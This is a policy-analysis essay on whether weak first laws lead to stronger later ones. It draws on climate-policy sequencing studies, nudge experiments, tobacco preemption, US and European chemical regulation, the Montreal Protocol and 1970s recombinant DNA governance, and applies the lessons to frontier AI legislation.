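Another problem with applying these cases to AI is that Germany's most effective early measure was a payment. A reporting law gives hardly anyone a new source of income, so there is less reason to expect it to start the kind of spiral Kelsey described. The closest parallels to the German payment in AI policy would be public money for testing laboratories or a legal requirement that creates a market for auditors.

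The framework does not rule out going straight to a strict regime. Pahle and colleagues build on the political scientist Paul Pierson's work on path dependence. Pierson thought that governments could jump from one path to another, but rarely did.

### What the climate statistics show

If easy measures help bring about hard ones, countries would tend to adopt the easy ones first. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, tested this on 15 large emitters that had a national carbon tax or emissions trading system by the end of 2020. They sorted climate policies into eight types, including subsidies, regulations, voluntary agreements and carbon pricing. In 12 of the 15 countries, carbon pricing tended to come last. If the order were random, carbon pricing would have come last in about two.

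They also counted how many combinations of policy type and economic sector each country had used, out of a possible 48. They paired each country that adopted a carbon price with a randomly chosen country that had not yet done so, and repeated the random pairing 1,000 times. Adopters had used about 11 more combinations on average, a statistically significant difference. Countries that had used more combinations also tended to start with a higher carbon price, but this result was less reliable because it depended more on which countries were in the sample.

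These findings fit the sequencing theory, but governments would also adopt easy measures first even if those measures did nothing to make the hard one easier. When Linsenmeier and colleagues controlled for differences such as national income and fossil fuel reserves, the link between earlier policies and carbon pricing became weaker and less significant. Causation may even run the other way, because a government that plans to introduce a carbon price has a reason to subsidize clean energy beforehand. Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim that the earlier policies caused the later one.

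The sample also has fewer independent cases than it seems. Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain all got carbon pricing from a single decision to create the European Union's emissions trading system. Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland were among the first countries to price carbon, but the study omits them because the data on their other policies were incomplete. If they introduced a price after only a few easier measures, a long sequence would look less necessary. The more recent adopters in the sample had fewer earlier policies, after allowing for differences between countries. They may have learned from others or benefited from cheaper technology.

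On average, countries took 5 to 18 years to move from their other policies to a carbon price. California's frontier AI law had been in force for less than a year in December 2026, so the absence of a stronger law by then would have been little evidence that it won't lead to one.

A much larger study is sometimes cited to support the same theory. *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,917 policies in 43 countries from 2000 to 2022. It compared each country with itself over time and adjusted for changes that affected all countries in a given year. Adding twenty policies was associated with a fall of about 1.1% in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output.

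In a side result, the number of climate policies in a country had a correlation of 0.71 with an index of their strictness. The authors interpret this as a sign of sequencing, in which policies become stricter as they accumulate. But they did not test whether an early weak policy made a later strict one more likely. Their count of policies also never falls, because the data leave out repeals. Since the number and strictness of climate policies both grew in many countries over these two decades, some correlation would be likely even if neither affected the other.

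Savin, Mundt and Bellanca (2024), in *The paradox of climate policy diffusion*, give a reason to distinguish the number of policies from their strictness. Using data from 1995 to 2020, they tested whether members of the G20, a group of large economies, follow their main trading partners, giving more weight to partners with more trade. When a country's partners had adopted one more new policy on average, the country adopted about 3% more new policies the following year. For market-based policies, such as carbon taxes, the figure was about 10%.

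The result for strictness was different. On a scale from 0 to 6, a one-point rise in the strictness of partners' market-based policies was associated with a 0.25-point fall in the country's own score the next year, after controlling for its previous score. Partners had no statistically significant effect on the strictness of climate policy overall. Savin and colleagues suggest that governments copy the appearance of each other's policies while competing for business with laxer rules. The fall in strictness occurred only in developed countries and grew in the later years of the sample.

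This is a correlation too, but it weakens the argument that modest laws will lead to stricter ones through imitation. It also suggests that the number of states with frontier AI laws is a poor measure of progress, because New York's weakened law counts as much as the stricter one in Illinois.

### Does a small measure reduce support for a large one?

Experiments can test causes directly, at least for public opinion. In 2019 three researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments on whether a painless climate measure weakens support for a carbon tax. The painless measure was a "nudge", a rule that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out, and the tax was $40 per ton of carbon dioxide.

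In the first experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing. The others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group but 55% in the second, even though people in the second group could choose both policies.

In some later versions of the experiment, participants decided about the nudge before they heard about the tax. Other versions dealt with retirement saving, with automatic enrollment in a pension plan as the nudge and a larger social security tax as the costly policy.

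| Experiment | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge available, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeated with 400 people | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, described as more costly | 46% | 38% |
| Costly carbon tax, second test | 45% | 26% |
| Costly carbon tax with a retirement nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, order of decisions varied | 61% | 43% |
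| Social security tax, order varied | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Social security tax, same graduates | 64% | 54% |

Three of these differences were not statistically significant on their own: the repeat of the first experiment, the version with a more costly tax, and the graduates' answers on social security. But the overall pattern is clear. People seem to have felt that a nudge on the same issue as the tax dealt with the problem. They were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once, because the retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax. More than half of the graduates had held jobs where they influenced policy, so experience does not seem to protect people from the effect.

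The last experiment tested two ways to keep the nudge from reducing support for the tax. When participants heard about the nudge first, 60% supported the tax. Support rose to 72% if they also learned that the nudge would make only a small difference to emissions, and to 73% if they learned that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Support for the nudge stayed about the same. A campaign that admits its first measure is inadequate may therefore keep more support for the next one than a campaign that celebrates the first as a solution.

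People in these experiments made hypothetical choices within minutes. A real law operates for years and may create beneficiaries or reveal new dangers in that time, which the experiments could not capture. They are good evidence that a small measure can relieve public pressure, but not that this effect outweighs the others. Researchers who study radical flank effects examine the related question of how a larger demand affects support for a smaller one.

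### The foot in the door

Supporters of staged asks sometimes cite the foot-in-the-door effect, a finding in psychology that people who agree to a small request may become more likely to agree to a larger one. In the best-known experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) had someone ask Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving on their lawns. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a very small sign on the same subject.

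Later experiments found a much weaker effect. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) combined the studies published since 1966 and found that the average effect was quite small. Nearly half showed no effect or the opposite of the predicted one.

Even a large effect would be hard to apply to a legislature. The usual explanation is that people who agree to a small favor start to see themselves as helpful and act accordingly. A legislature has no such self-image, and elections may replace many of its members between the first law and the second. Paid lobbyists may also oppose the second law, whereas nobody in the experiments was paid to argue against the large sign. A legislator who voted for a reporting law might support licensing to appear consistent, but could just as easily cite the earlier vote as proof of having done enough.

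### How long preemption lasted in tobacco control

The evidence on tobacco comes from actual laws over several decades, and it is one of the better examples of rules spreading from small places to large ones. American cities often acted first. In the 1990s some banned smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars, and many states did the same in the following decade.

Tobacco companies responded by asking state legislatures to forbid local rules stricter than the state's own. New Jersey passed the first such law in 1982, and by 1996 31 states had at least one. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, tracked what happened next. CDC's *State Preemption of Local Tobacco Control Policies* covers the 50 states and Washington, D.C.:

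| Type of local rule | States that preempted it at the end of 2000 | At the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking in workplaces and public places | 18 | 12 |
| Tobacco advertising | 18 | 18 |
| Young people's access to tobacco | 21 | 22 |
| Any of the three | 28 | 27 |

Preemption was therefore very persistent overall, but much less so for smoking in public places. Of the 18 states that preempted local smoking rules in 2000, eight had completely stopped by 2010, through legislation, ballot measures or court rulings. Over the same period, court rulings in New Hampshire and Washington added those two states to the list of states with preemption. Progress came late, and a 2005 review had found little of it, according to CDC's *State Preemption of Local Smoke-Free Laws*.

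The subjects probably differ because campaigners concentrated on smoke-free laws during the 2000s, while local efforts on advertising and youth access faded. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had also cast doubt on local advertising rules, so campaigners had less to gain from removing the state laws that blocked them. It seems that campaigners can undo preemption, but only with years of organized effort aimed specifically at it.

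Later figures show no overall decline in preemption. *Eliminate policies in states, territories, and the District of Columbia that preempt*, from the federal Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion (ODPHP), counts 31 states that preempted local tobacco rules in 2018 and 31 in 2023. These figures cannot be compared with the earlier ones because the newer count includes licensing rules and leaves out advertising, as ODPHP's *Data Methodology* explains.

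State limits on local tobacco laws can last for decades. Tennessee barred local smoke-free laws in 1994 and did not relax the rule until 2022, and then only for venues with age restrictions, according to *What is preemption?* by NACCHO, the national association of local health officials. Colorado repealed its preemption law in 2019. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better Tobacco Control Policy Starts Locally* (2022) reports that voters approved at least nine local tobacco tax increases within about three years of the repeal. This suggests that the law had been holding back measures that people wanted.

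Expiry dates worked much better than repeal campaigns. In the 2000s, Montana and Rhode Island adopted preemption of smoking rules with a set end date, and it ended on that date. The three-year limit on preemption in the Great American AI Act would have offered similar protection, unless Congress extended it.

### Separating the law from the concern behind it

Most of this evidence doesn't separate the effect of a weak first law from the effect of growing concern about the danger. Growing concern can produce a weak law and later a strong one, and in that case the strong law would have come even without the weak one.

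A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Of 100 places, half have high public concern and half have low concern. In the high-concern places, 80% pass a weak law and 50% later pass a strong one. In the low-concern places, 20% pass a weak law and 10% later pass a strong one. In this example, passing the weak law has no effect on whether a place passes the strong one.

| | Places with a weak law | Of these, later passed a strong law | Places without a weak law | Of these, later passed a strong law |
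|---|---|---|---|---|
| High concern | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Low concern | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 21 (42%) | 50 | 9 (18%) |

$p_1$ and $p_0$ are equal at each level of concern, but overall, strong laws are more than twice as common where a weak law came first. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that $p_1$ was much larger than $p_0$ and that there was a powerful ratchet.

The opposite error is also possible. Legislatures sometimes pass a weak law because powerful companies have made a strong one impossible. Strong laws will then be rare in places with weak ones, and an observer may conclude that the weak laws prevented them, when the companies were already doing so.

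A convincing study would compare places with similar levels of concern and similar industries, where something close to chance decided which of them passed the weak law. For example, a bill might pass or fail by one or two votes, a court might strike down a law on a technicality, or an American state might miss a wave of new laws because its legislature meets only every second year.

The researchers would have to define in advance what counts as a stronger law, since Savin and colleagues show that more laws do not always mean stricter ones. They would need to follow each place for perhaps 10 to 20 years and include places that repealed their laws or moved straight to a full regime. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference as large as 42% against 18%, at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about 53 places in each group. The total of about 106 is more than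 twice the number of American states.

Three state laws regulate frontier AI, all signed within about ten months of one another. More states may act, but if Congress then forbids states to go further, their failure to pass stronger laws will not be evidence of what effect the weak ones had.

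## What does chemical regulation show?

The US Congress took 40 years to fix the weak chemicals law it passed in 1976. A treaty on the ozone layer began in 1985 without limits, but by 1996 it had stopped nearly all production of the worst ozone-destroying chemicals in rich countries. The results of an American reporting rule and a strict European regime fall somewhere between these two. The differences depended little on how strict the first measure was and more on who had to prove what, whether the rules covered products already on sale, and whether each further step needed a new political victory.

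### A broad law that was hard to use

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over most industrial chemicals. The agency could demand tests, and it could limit a chemical's uses or ban it if it posed an "unreasonable risk". A campaigner in 1976 could fairly have called the law comprehensive, since it gave a regulator the power to ban products.

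Its weakness lay in the conditions on those powers. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and all of them could stay there without being tested. To order a company to test one, EPA first had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were heavily exposed to it, so it often needed some evidence of harm before it could obtain more. *Chemical Regulation*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, explains that EPA had to demonstrate certain risks before it could ask for the information.

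New chemicals faced a little more scrutiny. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before it started production and submit any safety data it had. But GAO found that the company did not have to test the chemical first, unless EPA had issued a special rule. Only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. EPA's scientists mostly estimated toxicity by comparing the new molecule with similar ones. If the agency did nothing within the review period, production could begin.

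Even so, the notices had some effect. By 2005 companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals, and EPA had taken some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of them. The record on old chemicals was far worse:

| Official count | Number |
|---|---|
| Chemicals in commerce in 1979, exempt from review | 62,000 |
| Chemicals with test results at EPA by 1991 | 22, of which EPA had assessed 13 |
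| Chemicals that EPA had required companies to test by 2006 | Fewer than 200 |
| Existing chemicals or classes that EPA had restricted by 2009 | 5 |

The 1991 figures come from GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991). The figures on required tests come from GAO's later testimony, which also describes a voluntary program to fill the gap. Companies agreed to provide data on about 2,800 chemicals produced in large volumes, but there were more than 200 others for which no company had volunteered.

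### How the asbestos ban failed

The act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. That phrase turned out to be the most damaging in the law, although it sounds sensible.

In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, a mineral fiber that causes cancer. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban. The judges did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous, but they objected that EPA had compared a ban only with doing nothing and had skipped the options in between, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses. They said the agency should have started with the least restrictive option, worked out its costs and benefits, and moved to a stricter one only if it was inadequate. The Toxic Substances Control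 Act listed seven kinds of measure, so for a rule on 20 products, EPA might have had to analyze six alternatives to a ban for each one, or 120 in all.

The court also objected to the rule's cost. EPA estimated that the whole rule would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life, which many regulators would accept. But the cost per life varied widely between products. The ban on asbestos pipe alone would have cost $128 million to $227 million to save three lives. The judges had a point about pipe, but their remedy required so much analysis that it protected products with a much better case for a ban.

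EPA did not try to ban another chemical under the original act. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the law a "dead letter" after this defeat. American asbestos use fell anyway, from about 803,000 metric tons in 1973 to a few hundred tons a year by the early 2020s, largely because of lawsuits by sick workers and the cost of insuring against them. But the courts could help workers only after they became ill.

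### What made the 2016 reform possible

From 2005 Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, repeatedly introduced bills that would have made companies prove their chemicals safe, but none passed. In 2013, shortly before his death, he agreed on a weaker bill with David Vitter, a Republican from Louisiana, which has many chemical plants. The bill left most of the burden of proof with the EPA, and after three more years of bargaining it became the Lautenberg Act of 2016. The House approved it 403 to 12.

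State laws helped persuade the chemical industry to negotiate. Under the 1976 act, an EPA rule on a chemical could override state rules, but EPA issued so few that the states remained mostly free to act. Maine, Washington and California passed laws in 2008 on chemicals in consumer products, and several states banned the plastic ingredient BPA from baby bottles. Manufacturers that sold nationwide faced a growing collection of state rules and customers who no longer trusted federal regulation. According to *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026), an Environmental Law Institute column by the industry-side lawyer Karyn Schmidt, business wanted a "predictable, reliable, and credible" federal system. Unions wanted safer workplaces, and environmental groups wanted more openness.

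The bargain resembled the one that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan struck over AI ten years later. The chemical industry accepted stronger federal powers, and in return the act let EPA's decisions override many future state restrictions. States could not impose new restrictions on some chemicals while EPA was evaluating them. Measures that states had taken before April 22, 2016, remained in effect.

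Pressure also came from Europe, which had by then adopted a stricter law, so many American exporters were already collecting the data that a stronger American law might require. The 1976 act had produced too little information for Congress to learn from it what to do next. It contributed to its own replacement mainly because EPA's inactivity left the states room to act.

### Ten years of the reformed law

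The reform removed the "least burdensome" requirement. EPA can now order tests without first proving a risk, must decide whether a new chemical is safe enough before anyone makes it, and must review existing ones by set deadlines. *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) attributes the change partly to long-standing concern that the agency lacked authority to obtain information and act on it.

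Progress is still slow. By early 2026 Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that specializes in chemicals, counted 38 chemicals in some stage of evaluation or rulemaking, with EPA behind schedule. The act requires at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals at a time, and each should normally take three years. At 20 every three years, EPA would need 9,300 years to evaluate the original 62,000. Not every chemical needs a full evaluation, but the calculation shows how slow regulation can be when an agency has to do the work of proof.

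EPA's asbestos ban has survived for now. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American industry still imported, with phase-out periods for products such as gaskets and the filters in chlorine plants. The Trump administration began to reconsider the ban in 2025 but dropped the attempt in July. On November 19, 2026, the court that had struck down the 1989 ban dismissed every challenge to the new one in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (Engelhardt 2026).

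However, the judges ruled only that the industry groups, the steelworkers' union and the public health groups had not proved standing, a direct enough injury to bring the case. They did not decide whether the ban was lawful. Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the union's bid for interim protection for workers who handle asbestos gaskets therefore failed too. The ban also does not cover asbestos already in buildings. Bergeson & Campbell's *Richard E. Engler, Ph.D. To Present On TSCA’s Next Chapter* (2026) reports that EPA spent the summer of 2026 gathering information for a rule on it.

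Two months before the asbestos decision, another panel of the same court closely reviewed a similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent common in paint strippers. EPA had banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and put strict controls on the other 13, according to Jones (2026) in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*. The court canceled both the rule and the finding of risk it was based on. Bergeson (2026) explains in *The East Fork Decision* that the judges held EPA to "substantial evidence", a tougher test than most agencies face.

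The 1976 act also required substantial evidence, and GAO reported that the court vacated the first asbestos ban because EPA lacked it. Congress removed the other obstacle that had defeated EPA in 1991 but kept this one. Courts have applied the standard to decisions not to regulate as well as to restrictions. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* notes that the Ninth Circuit sent back a rule on a flame retardant because EPA lacked evidence for leaving some exposures unregulated.

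The reform's critics had a chance to reopen it because EPA's authority under the act to charge companies fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The fees could cover up to a quarter of the program's costs or $25 million a year, whichever was less. Congress began hearings in 2025, and in early 2026 both chambers published drafts that would renew the fees and also change the law.

The House draft was broader than the Senate's. It would speed up approval of new chemicals and narrow the concerns EPA could raise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). The text from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) would let EPA consider a foreseeable use only if it was "more likely than not" to happen. EPA could not consider a use with a 40% chance, however dangerous it was. The Senate draft concentrated on new chemicals and would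 extend the fees by 20 years, Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) reported. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, pointed out that the Senate draft did not address the growing number of state restrictions, a problem that mattered to manufacturers.

SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) noted that more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate in August not to weaken the law. By November 12, after the Democrats' election victory, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably leave the rest alone (*The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*). If the fees lapse, EPA has to run the program entirely on the money Congress votes each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's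 *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act*. Expiry dates had helped campaigners against tobacco preemption, but here the expiring provision was the regulator's funding, so the deadline helped the companies that wanted concessions.

### A law that only required numbers

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturers that handled more than a set amount of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to estimate how much they released each year, and EPA had to publish the figures for each plant. The law set no limit on the releases, but it covered factories already operating, and EPA did not have to show that a plant was dangerous before asking for its figures.

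EPA published the first national figures in June 1989. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies listed in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value the day the figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the 40 companies with the largest unexpected falls in share price later cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries.

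Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999. How much of this was real is disputed, for several reasons:

- Companies estimated most of their releases and could change their method. Some of the early reductions came from relabeling waste as recycled material.
- The totals count pounds and ignore toxicity. A factory that replaces 100 pounds of a mild solvent with 10 pounds of a much more poisonous one reports a 90% improvement.
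- Other policies were at work. The phase-out of ozone-destroying solvents alone removed some of the largest entries from the inventory.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), by Scott de Marchi and Hamilton, compared the reports with readings from EPA's own air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large declines that companies reported. The reports for lead and nitric acid also had suspicious patterns of digits, of the kind auditors look for in invented accounts. Emissions probably fell, but by less than the headline figure, and nobody can say precisely how much of the fall was due to publishing the reports.

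Laws requiring action did follow. In July 1989, Massachusetts passed a law requiring large users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans to use less. By the mid-1990s, 14 states had some kind of planning requirement like this. Lori Bennear, in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), estimated that these requirements reduced plants' releases by about 30% for up to six years. The laws went only modestly beyond reporting, since most did not require companies to carry out their plans.

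Congress went further in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which ordered EPA to regulate 189 toxic air pollutants. EPA had set standards for just seven in the previous 20 years. Supporters of the amendments could now cite a national total of about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air emissions a year. The inventory gave them and the Massachusetts campaign better evidence, but it did not start either campaign. Congress had argued about air pollution throughout the 1980s, and acid rain and a new president had more to do with the timing of the amendments. Massachusetts legislators must have been working on their law already, because it passed only weeks after the national figures came out.

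The inventory also grew. In the 1990s EPA roughly doubled the list of chemicals and required mines and power plants to report. In 2006 it relaxed some reporting rules, and Congress reversed the change three years later. By then journalists, researchers and local groups used the data and complained when they lost some of it.

### Europe reverses the burden of proof

European law once had the same flaw as the American act. Companies had to test chemicals that reached the market after September 1981, but about 100,000 older ones could stay on sale without tests. Those older chemicals made up more than 99% of the volume sold. In 1993 the European Community began to evaluate the most worrying of them, and governments placed 141 on a priority list. The authorities finished few of the evaluations because they had to gather the evidence themselves.

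REACH, the regulation that replaced this system, took effect in June 2007. Its central rule is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one metric ton of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tons a year. Missing data used to protect companies, but under REACH a company that cannot provide the required data may not sell the substance.

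Requiring every file at once would have overwhelmed the agency and the laboratories, so old chemicals had three deadlines. Those sold in the largest volumes, along with some of the most hazardous, had to be in the register by November 2010, those above 100 tons by May 2013, and the rest by May 2018. No stage required a new vote. By the last deadline companies had registered 21,551 substances, while EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 over a much longer period.

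The two figures measure different things, since registering a chemical does not mean the agency has approved it. The agency checks that each file is complete but examines the content of only some files in detail. When German authorities reviewed the files for high-volume chemicals, they found that about a third broke the rules on data. Some companies had given weak reasons for leaving out a test.

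The reversal also only partly extends to the strongest powers. Companies need a licence to keep using especially dangerous substances on a list of 59 entries. To get one, they must show either that they control the risk or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict anything else, the authorities still have to demonstrate an unacceptable risk. In January 2023, five countries proposed restricting about 10,000 PFAS, very persistent chemicals found in products from frying pans to firefighting foam. Experts were still evaluating the proposal three years later.

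REACH has also been hard to strengthen. In 2020 the European Commission promised a revision that would require more data on some hazards and restrict whole groups of chemicals more quickly, but it missed its 2022 target date. By 2025 the Commission was talking more about simplification and competitiveness. Its internal review board rejected the draft impact assessment that September, and the year ended without a proposal. The phased deadlines had put into effect everything legislators agreed on in 2006, but going further required a new majority, and European politics had changed.

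### From an empty framework to a phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, partly under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The ban was one of the few times EPA used the act against an existing chemical. It worked because there were cheap alternatives, such as pumps and other propellants.

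Governments could not agree on international limits. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them only to research, exchange information and take unspecified "appropriate measures". It also provided for later agreements, called protocols. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required countries to freeze their use of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. This was too little to save the ozone layer, as many of the negotiators knew. But they had included a procedure for correcting the protocol, which works in this order:

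1. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years.
2. The parties use the reviews to decide whether to tighten the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers. Such a change is called an adjustment.
3. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, with extra conditions to protect different groups of countries. In practice they have always reached consensus.
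4. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, with no new ratification.

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. A government that had ratified the original 50% cut could be bound to the phase-out without another vote in its parliament. Critics can fairly object that this denies legislators a vote on later obligations. In this case, though, the countries kept a veto in practice, and they knew when they joined that the limits could change.

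The procedure cannot be used to cover a new chemical. The parties need an amendment to do that, and it applies only to countries that ratify it. They adopted one for HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, in 2016, and the United States took six years to ratify it.

Industry fought early controls, but its position shifted. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. American producers already expected limits at home and did not want European competitors to escape them. Some also hoped to sell the replacements, which would be more expensive and harder for small firms to make. Substitutes for many uses were not ready in 1987, but the prospect of binding limits gave companies a reason to develop them. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the technology panels then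 sped up that work. Engineers from the affected industries sat on the panels and found that they could eliminate CFCs sooner than their own companies had said.

The Montreal Protocol also barred its members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out costly. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to pay for the change. In a 2022 assessment, scientists projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

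A bare framework does not reliably lead to this. Governments copied the design in the 1992 climate convention, but its first protocol, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, set binding emissions limits only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Replacing fossil fuels threatened far more industries than replacing CFCs did.

### Comparing the four designs

| | Existing products | Who had to provide the proof | Built-in means of tightening |
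|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals law, 1976 | Stayed on sale unless EPA acted | EPA, for each chemical | None; each restriction needed a new rule that could survive a lawsuit |
| Toxics Release Inventory, 1986 | Covered from the first report | Companies supplied estimates; EPA needed evidence only to add a chemical | EPA could lengthen the list, and citizens and governors could petition it to do so |
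| REACH, 2006 | Covered in three stages by 2018 | Companies, to stay on the market; authorities, for most restrictions | Fixed deadlines and a growing list of chemicals that need permission |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Covered by shrinking limits | The parties, once, for each listed chemical; then users who wanted an exemption | Regular reviews and adjustments that bind without ratification |

The exemption for existing products did great damage in chemical regulation because a compound can stay on the market for a century. A similar exemption might matter less for AI models that run on their developers' servers, because companies replace those models within months. Models with public weights are closer to asbestos in old buildings, because they remain in use after the developer has replaced them with newer ones.

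Reversing the burden of proof produced far more information, but it works best where people know what makes a good test. Toxicologists had standard animal and laboratory tests long before REACH. Supporters of licensing conceded in 2023 that frontier models still lacked such tests. Under a "no data, no market" rule, companies would submit plenty of data, but a regulator still wouldn't know which models to refuse.

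The Montreal Protocol differs from the rest most clearly in its binding adjustments, although it also had the easiest problem. A small number of companies made CFCs, the science became very clear, and the producers could profit from the replacements. Frontier AI also comes from a small number of companies, but a company that gives up a dangerous capability usually has no equally profitable substitute to sell.

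An adjustment clause is still easy to copy. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, such as a new computing threshold, but the legislature must pass another bill to adopt them. An adjustment clause would let the agency change the threshold itself, within limits the legislature set in advance.

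## What does biotechnology regulation show?

American biologists voluntarily halted some genetic experiments in 1974, and federal guidelines replaced the halt two years later. Congress considered a licensing law in 1977 but dropped it, largely because the experiments had begun to look safer than people had feared. Britain began with voluntary licensing of embryo research and had a statutory regulator six years later. American controls on dangerous pathogens became much stricter after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In 2010, the US government first advised companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and it took 16 years to turn that advice into a condition of federal funding with serious penalties.

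### From a moratorium to guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually put the combined genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a cancer virus could escape and spread.

On July 26, 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to postpone the most worrying experiments. Scientists everywhere observed this moratorium, the first in the history of science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The following February, 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California. Most of the scientists agreed that the research should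 resume under strict guidelines.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued those guidelines in June 1976. They matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment ran from P1, which was little more than good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) explained that researchers also had to use weakened strains of *E. coli* that were less likely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment outright.

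These rules were strict, but companies and privately funded laboratories did not have to follow them. NIH grantees did, because NIH could withdraw their grants.

Senator Edward Kennedy thought the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private, and in 1975 he tried and failed to create a commission on scientific breakthroughs, according to *Germ line gene editing*. On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised debate on a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The city stopped the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents studied them, then allowed them under its own ordinance.

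### The licensing bills of 1977

In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies reviewed the existing laws, including the new Toxic Substances Control Act, and decided that regulating recombinant DNA required another law. The Environmental Law Reporter found near-consensus that some federal law would follow.

Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, was a comprehensive proposal. It would have set up a national commission to license research facilities, which *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, criticized at the time. Six of the commission's 11 members would have come from outside biology, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. Representative Paul Rogers proposed a House bill without a new commission. It would have had the health department apply the NIH approach to all research, public or private, and given states less freedom to add stricter rules.

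Fields reports that many researchers urged Congress that spring to set uniform national rules because they worried that local restrictions like the one in Cambridge would spread. Within months, many of them were fighting the Senate bill.

New evidence had made the danger look smaller. In June 1977, specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with foreign genes in it. Later that year, Stanley Cohen of Stanford University reported that living bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own, so the experiments were perhaps less unnatural than they had seemed. In *Legislative the Laboratories*, Sullivan found it ironic that the legislation was advancing just as some of the people who first raised the alarm decided the work could be perfectly safe.

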